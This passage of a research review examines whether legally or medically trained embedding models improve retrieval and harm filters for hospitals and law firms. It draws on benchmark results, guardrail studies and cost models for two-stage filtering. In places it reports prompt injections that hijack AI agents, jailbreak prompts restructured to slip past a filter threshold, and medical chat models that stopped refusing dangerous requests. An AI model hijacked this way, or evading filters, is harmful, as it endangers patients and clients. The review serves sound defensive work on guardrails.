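Isaacus ran the first of these tests. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question has a supporting passage among 4,876 from a manual on the subject, and they worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages. Kanon 2 found the right passage for 86 questions, Gemini for 53 and OpenAI's large embedding model for 52.

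In the second study, *CanLegalRAGBench*, a university team (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 532 questions of the kind a client or lawyer might ask about Canadian law. Law students and a paralegal answered them and identified the relevant cases. When the team split the documents into passages of up to 4,096 characters, Gemini scored 0.472 (nDCG@10, here out of 1) and Kanon 2 scored 0.394. Qwen3 8B and Google's small EmbeddingGemma model also beat Kanon 2.

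The two studies differ in country, type of document and style of question, and any of these could explain the reversal. A law firm therefore can't assume that Kanon 2's 33-point lead on Victorian criminal law would carry over to its own files. Passage length doesn't explain the reversal, because Kanon 2 also trailed Gemini on passages of 1,024 characters. Incomplete labels probably don't either. Experts reassessed the search results for 30 questions and found relevant cases that the original labels had missed, but the ranking of the best systems hardly changed.

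Zhao and colleagues also found that basic embedding search worked better for questions written in a lawyer's style than in a layperson's. A filter could also have difficulty matching plain and professional versions of the same harmful request, so its stored examples should include both.

### Finding the right paragraph in UK judgments

A judgment may cover many issues, so a lawyer who finds the right case still has to find the right paragraph. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested whether models could do this. Each of its 4,403 test queries was a paragraph citing a specific paragraph of an earlier case, with the citation hidden. The models had to pick the cited paragraph from 8,739 candidates.

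They tested eight embedding models as released and again after training them on 15,363 examples from the same collection. The training used other paragraphs of the cited case as hard negatives. The table gives the share of queries for which a model ranked the cited paragraph first. In the "with context" columns, each text also includes the paragraphs before and after it.

| Model | Single paragraph, as released | Single paragraph, after training | With context, as released | With context, after training |
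|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinghy Law 4B (legal) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 4B (general) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B (general) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| BGE-M3 (general) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Nomic (general) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| BERT (general word prediction) | – | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Legal-BERT (legal word prediction) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.18 |

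As released, the legal model did no better than a general model of the same size on single paragraphs, but did slightly better with context. Premasiri and Ranasinghe describe legal-domain models as among the strongest here, but Dinghy Law is the only clear example. They chose two other models because they ranked high on MLEB, but general models can also rank high on it.

The results after training are erratic. Nomic nearly doubled its score on single paragraphs, while Qwen3 0.6B almost stopped working. Every model had the same training settings, including batches of only four examples and a loss function designed for models that represent a text by weighted vocabulary words. These settings probably suited some models badly, so the collapses are weak evidence against legal training in general, but they show that a firm should retest a model after training it.

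### Models that only predict legal words

Legal-BERT, released in 2020, is the legal counterpart of BioBERT. Its developers trained it to predict hidden words in legislation, court cases and contracts. In the UK test, it scored 12 points lower than plain BERT on single paragraphs after both models received the same further training, but the results were erratic and should be treated with caution. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which statutes apply to the facts of a case. Legal-BERT's embeddings also gave worse results there, on both test collections, than those of Sentence-BERT, a general model trained to compare sentences.

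*Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (Novotna and Harasta, 2025) found a much larger gap. It compared OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large with a BERT-style model trained from scratch on more than 30,000 decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court. The task was to find decisions similar to each of 2,000 others. The BERT-style model was trained only on word prediction, which took seven days on one graphics processor.

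The OpenAI model scored 0.190 on nDCG@10 using only the facts section of each decision. The court-trained model scored 0.060 on the same section and 0.090 on whole decisions. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

All three scores are low partly because of the labels. Novotna and Harasta measured how similar two decisions were by the keywords court staff had given both, with rare keywords counting more. But staff assigned keywords inconsistently over three decades. Five leading decisions on whether suspects can refuse to give DNA samples should all count as close matches, yet no two of them had an overlap above 0.33 out of 1. This noise affects both models, so it doesn't explain why one did so much better.

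Novotna and Harasta suggest that the gap arose because the OpenAI model learned from far more text and their own model wasn't trained to compare documents. The lack of such training also undermined many of the clinical comparisons. The study is good evidence that a model trained only to predict words in 30,000 court decisions can't replace a modern embedding model, but it provides little evidence about how further training on legal text would affect a modern embedding model.

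### Adding legal training to a modern model

Baba Ahmadi and colleagues split each EU environmental law into its introductory block, which gives the type of act, date and subject, and the remaining text. They then used contrastive training to teach three embedding models to match the two parts. On 227 English laws held back from training, Qwen3 0.6B ranked the right text first 85.0% of the time before this training and 94.3% afterwards. The larger Qwen3 4B scored 85.9% without this training.

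Training the same small model only on Latvian laws raised its English score to 91.2%. The team takes this as a sign that the model learned legal content that carries over between languages. It may also have learned the format of the task, since introductory blocks follow much the same pattern in every language. If that explains the gain, it would be less useful for any other purpose.

Saka (2026), in *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny*, used a more elaborate method to build a legal model with 0.6 billion parameters. In the first stage, distillation, the small model learns to reproduce a larger model's embeddings and the similarities between them. The second stage is contrastive training on 3.4 million pairs of legal queries and passages, including 150,000 that legal professionals created.

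GreenLeaf scored 75.11 on a newer version of MLEB, about five points above Qwen3 (69.9) and further above BGE-M3 (61.5), both general models of the same size. These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 table because the newer version adds two datasets, on which GreenLeaf did badly. On the original ten datasets, GreenLeaf's published scores average 80.6, about three and a half points above Qwen3 0.6B's 2025 average of 77.1.

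Saka also retrained the model with different kinds of negatives:

| Negatives used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the other texts in the batch | 66.45 |
| Random texts added | 68.83 |
| Hard negatives chosen without legal criteria | 71.52 |
| Hard negatives chosen with legal criteria | 75.11 |

The first two versions scored below the untuned Qwen3 0.6B, despite training on millions of legal pairs. The choice of negatives determined whether legal training produced a better model than general training did. This fits the earlier argument that contrastive training teaches a model little when topic alone identifies the right match.

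The human-made pairs seem to matter just as much. Without them the score fell to 66.91, although they make up only 4.4% of the data. They include bar-exam questions, as does the benchmark. Saka took them from different jurisdictions and periods to avoid overlap, but training on questions in the same style may still have helped.

### When legal training helps

Legal training helps most clearly when a developer starts with a capable embedding model, trains it to match texts, and uses it on documents similar to the training text. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues obtained their results under all three conditions. Hard negatives seem to improve performance a good deal, though the best evidence comes from Saka, who built the model being evaluated.

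The benefit is largest for small models. On the original ten MLEB datasets, GreenLeaf scored 80.6, close to the 82.0 of Qwen3 4B, a general model more than six times its size. Kanon 2, which has 1.8 billion parameters according to Saka, beat even Qwen3 8B. This could matter to a law firm that keeps client documents on its own computers and can't run a large model there. A firm with more computing power might get a similar improvement from a larger general model.

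Training a model only to predict words is as poor a choice in law as in medicine. Even a well-trained legal model may lose its advantage in another jurisdiction or on another type of document, as Kanon 2 did in Canada.

### Lawful and unlawful versions of the same act

None of these tests measures whether a model can separate a lawful act from an unlawful version of it. A company may shred old files under its normal retention policy, but shredding the same files to keep them from a court is obstruction of justice. A legal search engine should return the same rules for both, so a model can score well on search while giving the two acts similar embeddings.

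MLEB's privacy dataset is about whether organisations broke the law, but a model can match the facts to the ruling by the subject of the complaint. UK-PRBENCH requires finer distinctions, between paragraphs of the same judgment, but these are based on whether a later court cited each paragraph. GreenLeaf's hard negatives concern differences in jurisdiction, period and legal doctrine. Saka reports a 23% improvement on "fine-grained legal distinction tasks" without describing the tasks. Poly-Guard does have harmful and harmless requests under the same rule, but its developers tested only guardrails on them.

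One of Zhao and colleagues' examples suggests that legal training doesn't solve the problem. A user asked what happens to an ex-partner who keeps entering the user's home after being told not to. Kanon 2 and Qwen3 both retrieved a case in which police entered a suspect's home during a murder investigation. Both texts concern entering a home without permission, but the legal significance depends on who entered and why.

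*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) is the closest systematic test. Baral took sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and made one small edit to each that changed its legal effect. Some edits replaced *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), others swapped the insurer and the insured, and others multiplied an amount by ten. The 373 edited sentences had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.93 with the originals.

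Baral measured how far each edit moved a model's similarity score, as a fraction of the distance from an identical sentence to an unrelated one:

fraction = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

A result of 1 means the model treats the edited sentence like an unrelated one, and 0 means the edit makes no difference. For the multilingual model LaBSE, the average scores were 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.972 for edited ones and 0.292 for unrelated ones, so its result is 0.028 / 0.708, or about 0.04. The four sentence-embedding models ranged from 0.024 to 0.039. A model that processes both sentences together and predicts whether each follows from the other reached 0.670.

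As with the two methotrexate orders, a filter that stored a false "may" version of a clause would probably block the true "must" version too. Baral didn't include harmless edits of the same size, so the test doesn't show whether the embeddings reflect the change in legal meaning or only the changed word. The test also doesn't rule out that a trained classifier could use the small shift between the embeddings.

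All four embedding models were general-purpose, so we don't know whether one trained on legal text would do better. The task is hard even for much larger models. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 had to pick the statutes that applied to a case from groups of easily confused ones. When at least one statute in a group applied, it picked exactly the right ones only 58.6% of the time. Adding a system that checked its choices raised this to 88.7%.

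## Does domain training make a better harm filter?

MedTE, the model trained on medical pairs, scores higher on average than its general-purpose starting model across medical tasks, and Kanon 2 leads the legal benchmark. These results don't show that a filter built on either model would catch more clinical or legal harm. A model scores well on a search test by placing texts on the same subject close together, but a harm filter often has to tell such texts apart.

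Training on clinical or legal text could improve a filter, weaken it or make no difference. No published study appears to compare how well general and domain-trained embedding filters detect harmful clinical or legal content. The closest evidence suggests that labelled examples of the harm matter more than the encoder's training text.

### Why better search may not help

Suppose a clinic manager asks how to bill for therapy sessions that never took place, and a colleague asks how to correct a bill for those sessions. The first is a request for help with fraud, and the second is a harmless request on the same subject. A model that does well on search may give the two almost the same embedding, as with the lawful and unlawful shredding of files.

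If the two embeddings have length 1 and differ only in one number, which is h for the fraud and −h for the correction, their cosine similarity is:

cos = 1 − 2h²

With h = 0.3, the similarity is 0.82. If medical training increases the subject's share of the embedding and shrinks h to 0.1, the similarity rises to 0.98. Search may improve, but a filter that stores the fraudulent request becomes more likely to block the correction. A trained classifier could still give h a large weight, but it would probably need more examples to find such a small difference among the others.

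Medical training could also have the opposite effect. A model that learns what "upcoding" means may place it closer to other words for fraud, which would increase h. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the training data ever requires the model to tell twins apart. Saka's legal hard negatives apparently did not require this.

Harm labels can teach a filter to distinguish harmful text from its harmless twin, a nearly identical text, if the training examples include both. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes classifiers that use language models' internal activity to detect hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. When the researchers added a copy of each attack with only the hidden instruction removed to the training data, the share of these clean copies wrongly flagged fell from 59% to 17%. But in new applications, the share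 of plain attacks caught also fell, from 89% to 58%. A hospital that trains its filter on twins should therefore check that it still catches obvious harm.

### Separating texts on the same subject

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested how well frozen embeddings separate safe from unsafe answers to the same prompts, so the subject stayed fixed. The test covered four general-purpose encoders and three datasets of general harm, two of them with human labels.

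One rule scored each new answer by its similarity to the average embedding of known safe answers. On the two human-labelled datasets, its AUROC was between 0.457 and 0.545, about the same as guessing. On the third, which language models had labelled, it was between 0.358 and 0.405, so unsafe answers were usually closer to the safe average than safe answers were.

This can happen because the rule takes no account of where the unsafe answers lie. If s and u are the average embeddings of safe and unsafe answers, the average score of safe answers exceeds that of unsafe ones by:

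gap = (s · s − s · u) / ‖s‖

Suppose s = (0.6, 0.1) and u = (0.7, −0.1). Then s · s is 0.37 and s · u is 0.41, so the gap is negative and the unsafe answers score higher. Scoring answers along s − u instead makes the gap ‖s − u‖², which can't be negative. On the human-labelled data, this second rule had an AUROC of 0.588 to 0.738, and logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.632 to 0.843.

A hospital therefore can't get a reliable filter by averaging its archive of correct orders and measuring how close each new order is to that average. The hospital also needs some examples of dangerous orders, though perhaps not many. In Kadadekar's tests, 80 to 634 labelled unsafe answers were enough to recover most of the improvement.

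Even the improved rule would be a poor filter by itself. When the threshold was set to let through about 5% of unsafe answers in one human-labelled dataset, the rule accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe ones. Clinical twins could be easier or harder to separate.

### Encoders trained on harm labels

Developers can train the encoder itself to separate harmful from harmless text, instead of leaving it frozen. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) describes an early example, a guardrail built from DistilBERT, a small general language model with 67 million parameters. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 8,637 texts from AEGIS, NVIDIA's human-labeled safety dataset.

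Each training step compares an anchor text A with a text P that has the same label and a text N that has a different one:

loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, usually 1. Suppose A is the daily methotrexate order, P is another dangerous order at a distance of 0.8 from A, and N is the correct weekly order at a distance of 0.1 from A. The loss is 1.7, so training pushes the two methotrexate orders apart until N is at least 1 further from A than P is.

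The guardrail scored an F1 of 0.89 on 1,037 test texts, matching WildGuard, which has about 100 times as many parameters. Zheng and colleagues apparently chose its settings based on test scores, which may have slightly inflated the result. In a separate comparison, more labels clearly helped, raising F1 from 0.82 with a fifth of the training data to 0.87 with all of it.

This guardrail would probably do badly in a hospital or law firm. Its training data contained only one example of fraud. The team also treated harm detection as sorting texts by topic, and avoided encoders trained to recognise contradictions because contradictory statements usually share a topic. The daily and weekly methotrexate orders share a topic but contradict each other, so a clinical filter needs to be able to recognise contradictions.

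More recent work uses a different method but still focuses on general harm. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes an encoder trained to give two prompts a higher similarity when they have the same label than when one is harmful and the other harmless.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained encoders with 22 million to 304 million parameters to classify prompts and mark the words that make them unsafe. The table shows the largest version's F1 score, out of 100, on three sets of general prompts.

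| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

On every test set, the model trained on data from the same source did best, usually by a wide margin. A clinical test set would differ from all three in subject and style, so performance could drop even more.

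The model also relies heavily on a few words. On AEGIS 2.0, hiding the one word it rated most clearly unsafe cut its F1 from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding three cut it to 37.8. A polite request for legal misconduct may contain no such words.

### A medical encoder with clinical safety labels

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, come closest to testing whether a medical encoder makes a better clinical filter. They sorted Korean queries to a medical chatbot into 21 classes that cover both safety and the kind of information needed to answer. One class covers medical crime, such as faking symptoms to get morphine. Another covers high medical risk, such as asking whether to increase the dose of a diabetes drug without seeing a doctor. GPT-4o-mini proposed the labels, and five people reviewed them.

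The team trained five BERT models on the same labels. One of them, Km-BERT, had already been trained on medical text. The table shows their accuracy over all 21 classes.

| Model | Earlier training text | About 75 examples per class | 200 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Km-BERT | Korean medical | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Kr-BERT | general Korean | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Klue-BERT | general Korean | 66.8% | 75.0% |
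| Ko-BERT | general Korean | 57.1% | 73.0% |
| m-BERT | many languages | 61.2% | 70.4% |

The extra examples raised every model's accuracy by 5 to 16 points. Km-BERT led the next best model by only 3.6 points with few examples and 1.0 point with more. The percentages imply a test set of 196 queries, so those leads amount to about seven queries and two queries. In another experiment, with 100 examples per class and a different source of toxic queries, the general-purpose Klue-BERT beat Km-BERT, 88.5% to 85.9%. Seo and colleagues conclude that medical training gave no clear advantage.

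Medical training may still reduce the number of labelled examples a hospital needs, which would be valuable because clinicians' time is expensive, but the test is too small to tell. It also combines harmful and harmless classes in one score, and it trains the whole model instead of a classifier on frozen embeddings. Km-BERT, like BioBERT, learned by predicting hidden words, so a model trained on pairs of medical texts, such as MedTE, might do better.

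Labelled specialist examples also helped ExpGuard, a much larger filter. Without them, its F1 on specialist prompts fell by eight points. Neither result separates the effect of the encoder from the effect of the labels on a test of specialist harm.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A 2×2 experiment could separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of the harm labels by combining each of two encoders with each of two sets of labels. For medicine, GTE-Base and its medically trained version, MedTE, would be a good pair of encoders. For law, the pair could be the small Qwen3 model before and after contrastive training on legal text.

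The researchers would freeze both encoders and fit the same logistic regression to each. The general labels would come from public safety data. Clinicians or lawyers would write the domain labels, giving each harmful text a legitimate twin, and both sets would be the same size. Each filter's threshold would produce a 5% false-alarm rate on a separate collection of harmless professional texts. The result is four recall figures:

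| | General harm labels | Clinical harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| General encoder | A | B |
| Medical encoder | C | D |

B − A is the benefit of clinical labels with a general encoder, and C − A is the benefit of a medical encoder without clinical labels. D − B, the comparison that matters most to a buyer, is the benefit of a medical encoder once the hospital has clinical labels. The invented results below show how to interpret different outcomes.

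| A | B | C | D | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 41% | 76% | Labels provide nearly all the benefit, so the hospital can keep its general encoder. |
| 40% | 60% | 42% | 80% | The medical encoder holds useful information, but the classifier needs clinical labels to use it. |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 78% | The medical encoder links specialist terms to ordinary harm, so changing the encoder helps even without new labels. |
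| 40% | 75% | 35% | 65% | Medical training has made harmful texts and their twins harder to separate. |
| 40% | 45% | 41% | 46% | A simple classifier can't find the difference in either embedding. |

The results from Korean queries and from ExpGuard make the first outcome the most likely, at least for technical terms. If the last outcome occurred, the next step would be to train the encoder itself on twins, so it would be worth including that version as a fifth filter from the start. The researchers should also report technical terms, polite misconduct and wrong advice separately, because a medical encoder could help with one and not the others.

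Someone other than the author of the training examples should write the test, since one repair in Frias's audit fell almost to chance on separately written examples. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop for a language-model filter in an exercise-coaching chatbot. The filter's accuracy was 92% on examples the team had curated and 85% on 100 examples from ten outside researchers. The second figure rose to 91% after the team corrected seven labels. Most of the apparent drop may therefore come from outsiders mislabeling difficult cases, so at least two experts should check every label in a clinical test.

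The clinical test also needs a check for differences in style. In Kadadekar's audit, a classifier that used only 12 simple features of style, such as length and punctuation, reached an AUROC of 0.640 on one dataset. If a similar classifier did well on the clinical test, that would show that the harmful texts and their twins differ in style as well as in harm.

The test also needs enough harmful texts to show which filter is better. If two filters disagree on 15% of them, a test with 1,000 harmful texts would measure a five-point difference in recall to within about 2.4 points. With 100 harmful texts, the margin would be about 7.5 points, which is larger than the difference.

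### False alarms on professional text

A clinical filter with high recall could still be unusable if it keeps blocking harmless text from clinicians, patients or lawyers. An average can hide these false alarms, just as it can hide missed specialist harm. If 2% of a hospital's harmless texts come from toxicologists, and the filter blocks 60% of those but only 3.9% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%.

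*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited three guardrail models and four filters that developers use to remove text from training data. Two linguistics students judged 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One filter flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine the blood clots inside, and a guardrail labeled the same sentence controversial under "unethical acts".

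These percentages cover only flagged sentences, including many that the team chose because the systems disagreed on them, so they are not false-alarm rates. All the sentences came from documents that mention gender or regional origin, and the students decided whether to keep text for training, not whether a chatbot should answer a request. The audit therefore can't show how often a filter would block a doctor's request.

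The guardrails' decisions agreed to some extent with a list of banned sexual words, which ignores context. A filter that also ignores context could wrongly flag harmless texts in urology, gynaecology or a sexual-assault case, where such words are routine. A hospital or law firm should include ordinary texts from these fields among its harmless training examples and measure false alarms for each department.

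Blocking can have a drawback even when the request is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that an input filter returns a standard refusal before the chat model can write one suited to the situation. A patient who asks about an overdose may need a crisis line or a doctor, so the standard refusal should offer that help.

### Keeping the filter up to date

Clinical and legal knowledge changes as regulators approve drugs and legislators amend deadlines. Choi and colleagues say that ExpGuard's data needs periodic updates because harmful content and tactics evolve. To update a filter that uses a frozen encoder, the operator only has to refit the classifier on new examples.

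Retraining the encoder is more work because it changes all the embeddings, so the operator has to recompute the stored examples, refit the classifier and choose a new threshold. A hospital that can do this only once a year would do better to keep the encoder fixed and focus on adding new examples. It still needs an expert to revise the old ones, since a change in dosing guidance can make the label on an old order wrong.

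### Sending difficult texts to a second model

In a two-stage design, the embedding filter handles the easy texts and sends the rest to a language-model judge, which can apply written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's version, which uses a small classifier instead of an embedding filter. The first stage never refuses a request itself, so more false alarms are acceptable.

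That first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and accounts for about 77% of the total cost, which implies that about 10% of exchanges reach the second stage. If checking an exchange costs 1 unit at the first stage and 3 at the second, the average is about 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for sending everything to the larger model.

The usual rule sends the judge any text that scores close to the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a margin of 0.15 on either side. With Reflex-Guard's threshold of 0.25, the judge would check texts that score between 0.10 and 0.40. The dangerous methotrexate order in the earlier example scored just under 0.10, so it would pass without a second check.

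A filter can score unfamiliar harmful text far below its threshold. Ahmed and colleagues had to lower Reflex-Guard's threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to detect one kind of restructured jailbreak prompt. Harmful specialist text may cause the same problem, because a filter trained without examples of it won't necessarily score it as borderline.

A safer rule would also send the judge every text on a risky subject, such as drug doses or contact with witnesses. Domain-trained encoders are good at recognising subjects, so clinical or legal training may be more useful for choosing which texts to check than for deciding which are harmful.

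To estimate the added cost and delay, assume that:

- a hospital screens 10,000 texts a day;
- the embedding filter takes 40 milliseconds, close to Reflex-Guard's time;
- the judge takes 1,612 milliseconds, as Broyde and Joshi's cloud model did;
- each check uses 800 input tokens at $1 per million and 50 output tokens at $5 per million, or $0.00105 in total;
- the filter alone catches 40% of specialist harm, and the judge catches 80% of what it sees.

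The 80% figure lies between the shares of harmful medical prompts that WildGuard and ExpGuard caught. Suppose also that 15% of harmful specialist texts score near the threshold, and that choosing texts by subject sends 95% of them all to the judge. In the third row of the table, the judge makes the final decision on every flagged, uncertain or specialist text.

| Texts the judge checks | Number per day | Average delay | Judge's cost per day | Specialist harm caught |
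|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 ms | $0 | 40% |
| Uncertain texts | 500 | 121 ms | $0.53 | 52% |
| Flagged, uncertain and specialist texts | 2,500 | 443 ms | $2.63 | 76% |
| All texts, with no embedding filter | 10,000 | 1,612 ms | $10.50 | 80% |

Money is a minor concern at this scale, since even checking every text would cost less than $4,000 a year. Delay matters more. In the third row, three quarters of users wait 40 milliseconds and the rest wait about 1.65 seconds. Adding the judge should reduce false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the filter alone would block about 500 harmless texts a day, whereas a judge with the same rate on the 2,500 texts it checks would block about 125.

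These savings depend on the first stage handling enough texts correctly. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that most two-stage systems were no more accurate than the better of their two stages. In one non-safety case, a weak first stage sent 95% of the items to the second stage, so the system saved almost nothing. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a first stage saves money only if the share of texts it settles exceeds its cost divided by the next stage's cost. That share can fall as traffic changes, so the operator should keep measuring it. The operator should also have an expert review a random sample of the texts that never reach the judge, because these will include the harmful texts the filter missed.

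A cloud judge would also receive patients' and clients' texts, whereas a local guardrail model would avoid sending them out. Islam and Surdeanu list 59 milliseconds for the smallest Llama Guard 3 on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, the average delay in the third row would fall to about 55 milliseconds. But that model missed more than half of the harmful requests in Poly-Guard's legal test, so a law firm would need a better local judge. A medically tuned chat model may not be a good judge for a hospital either, since some of those in the MedHarm test had largely stopped refusing dangerous requests. The hospital could test candidate judges on the same twins it uses to test the filter.
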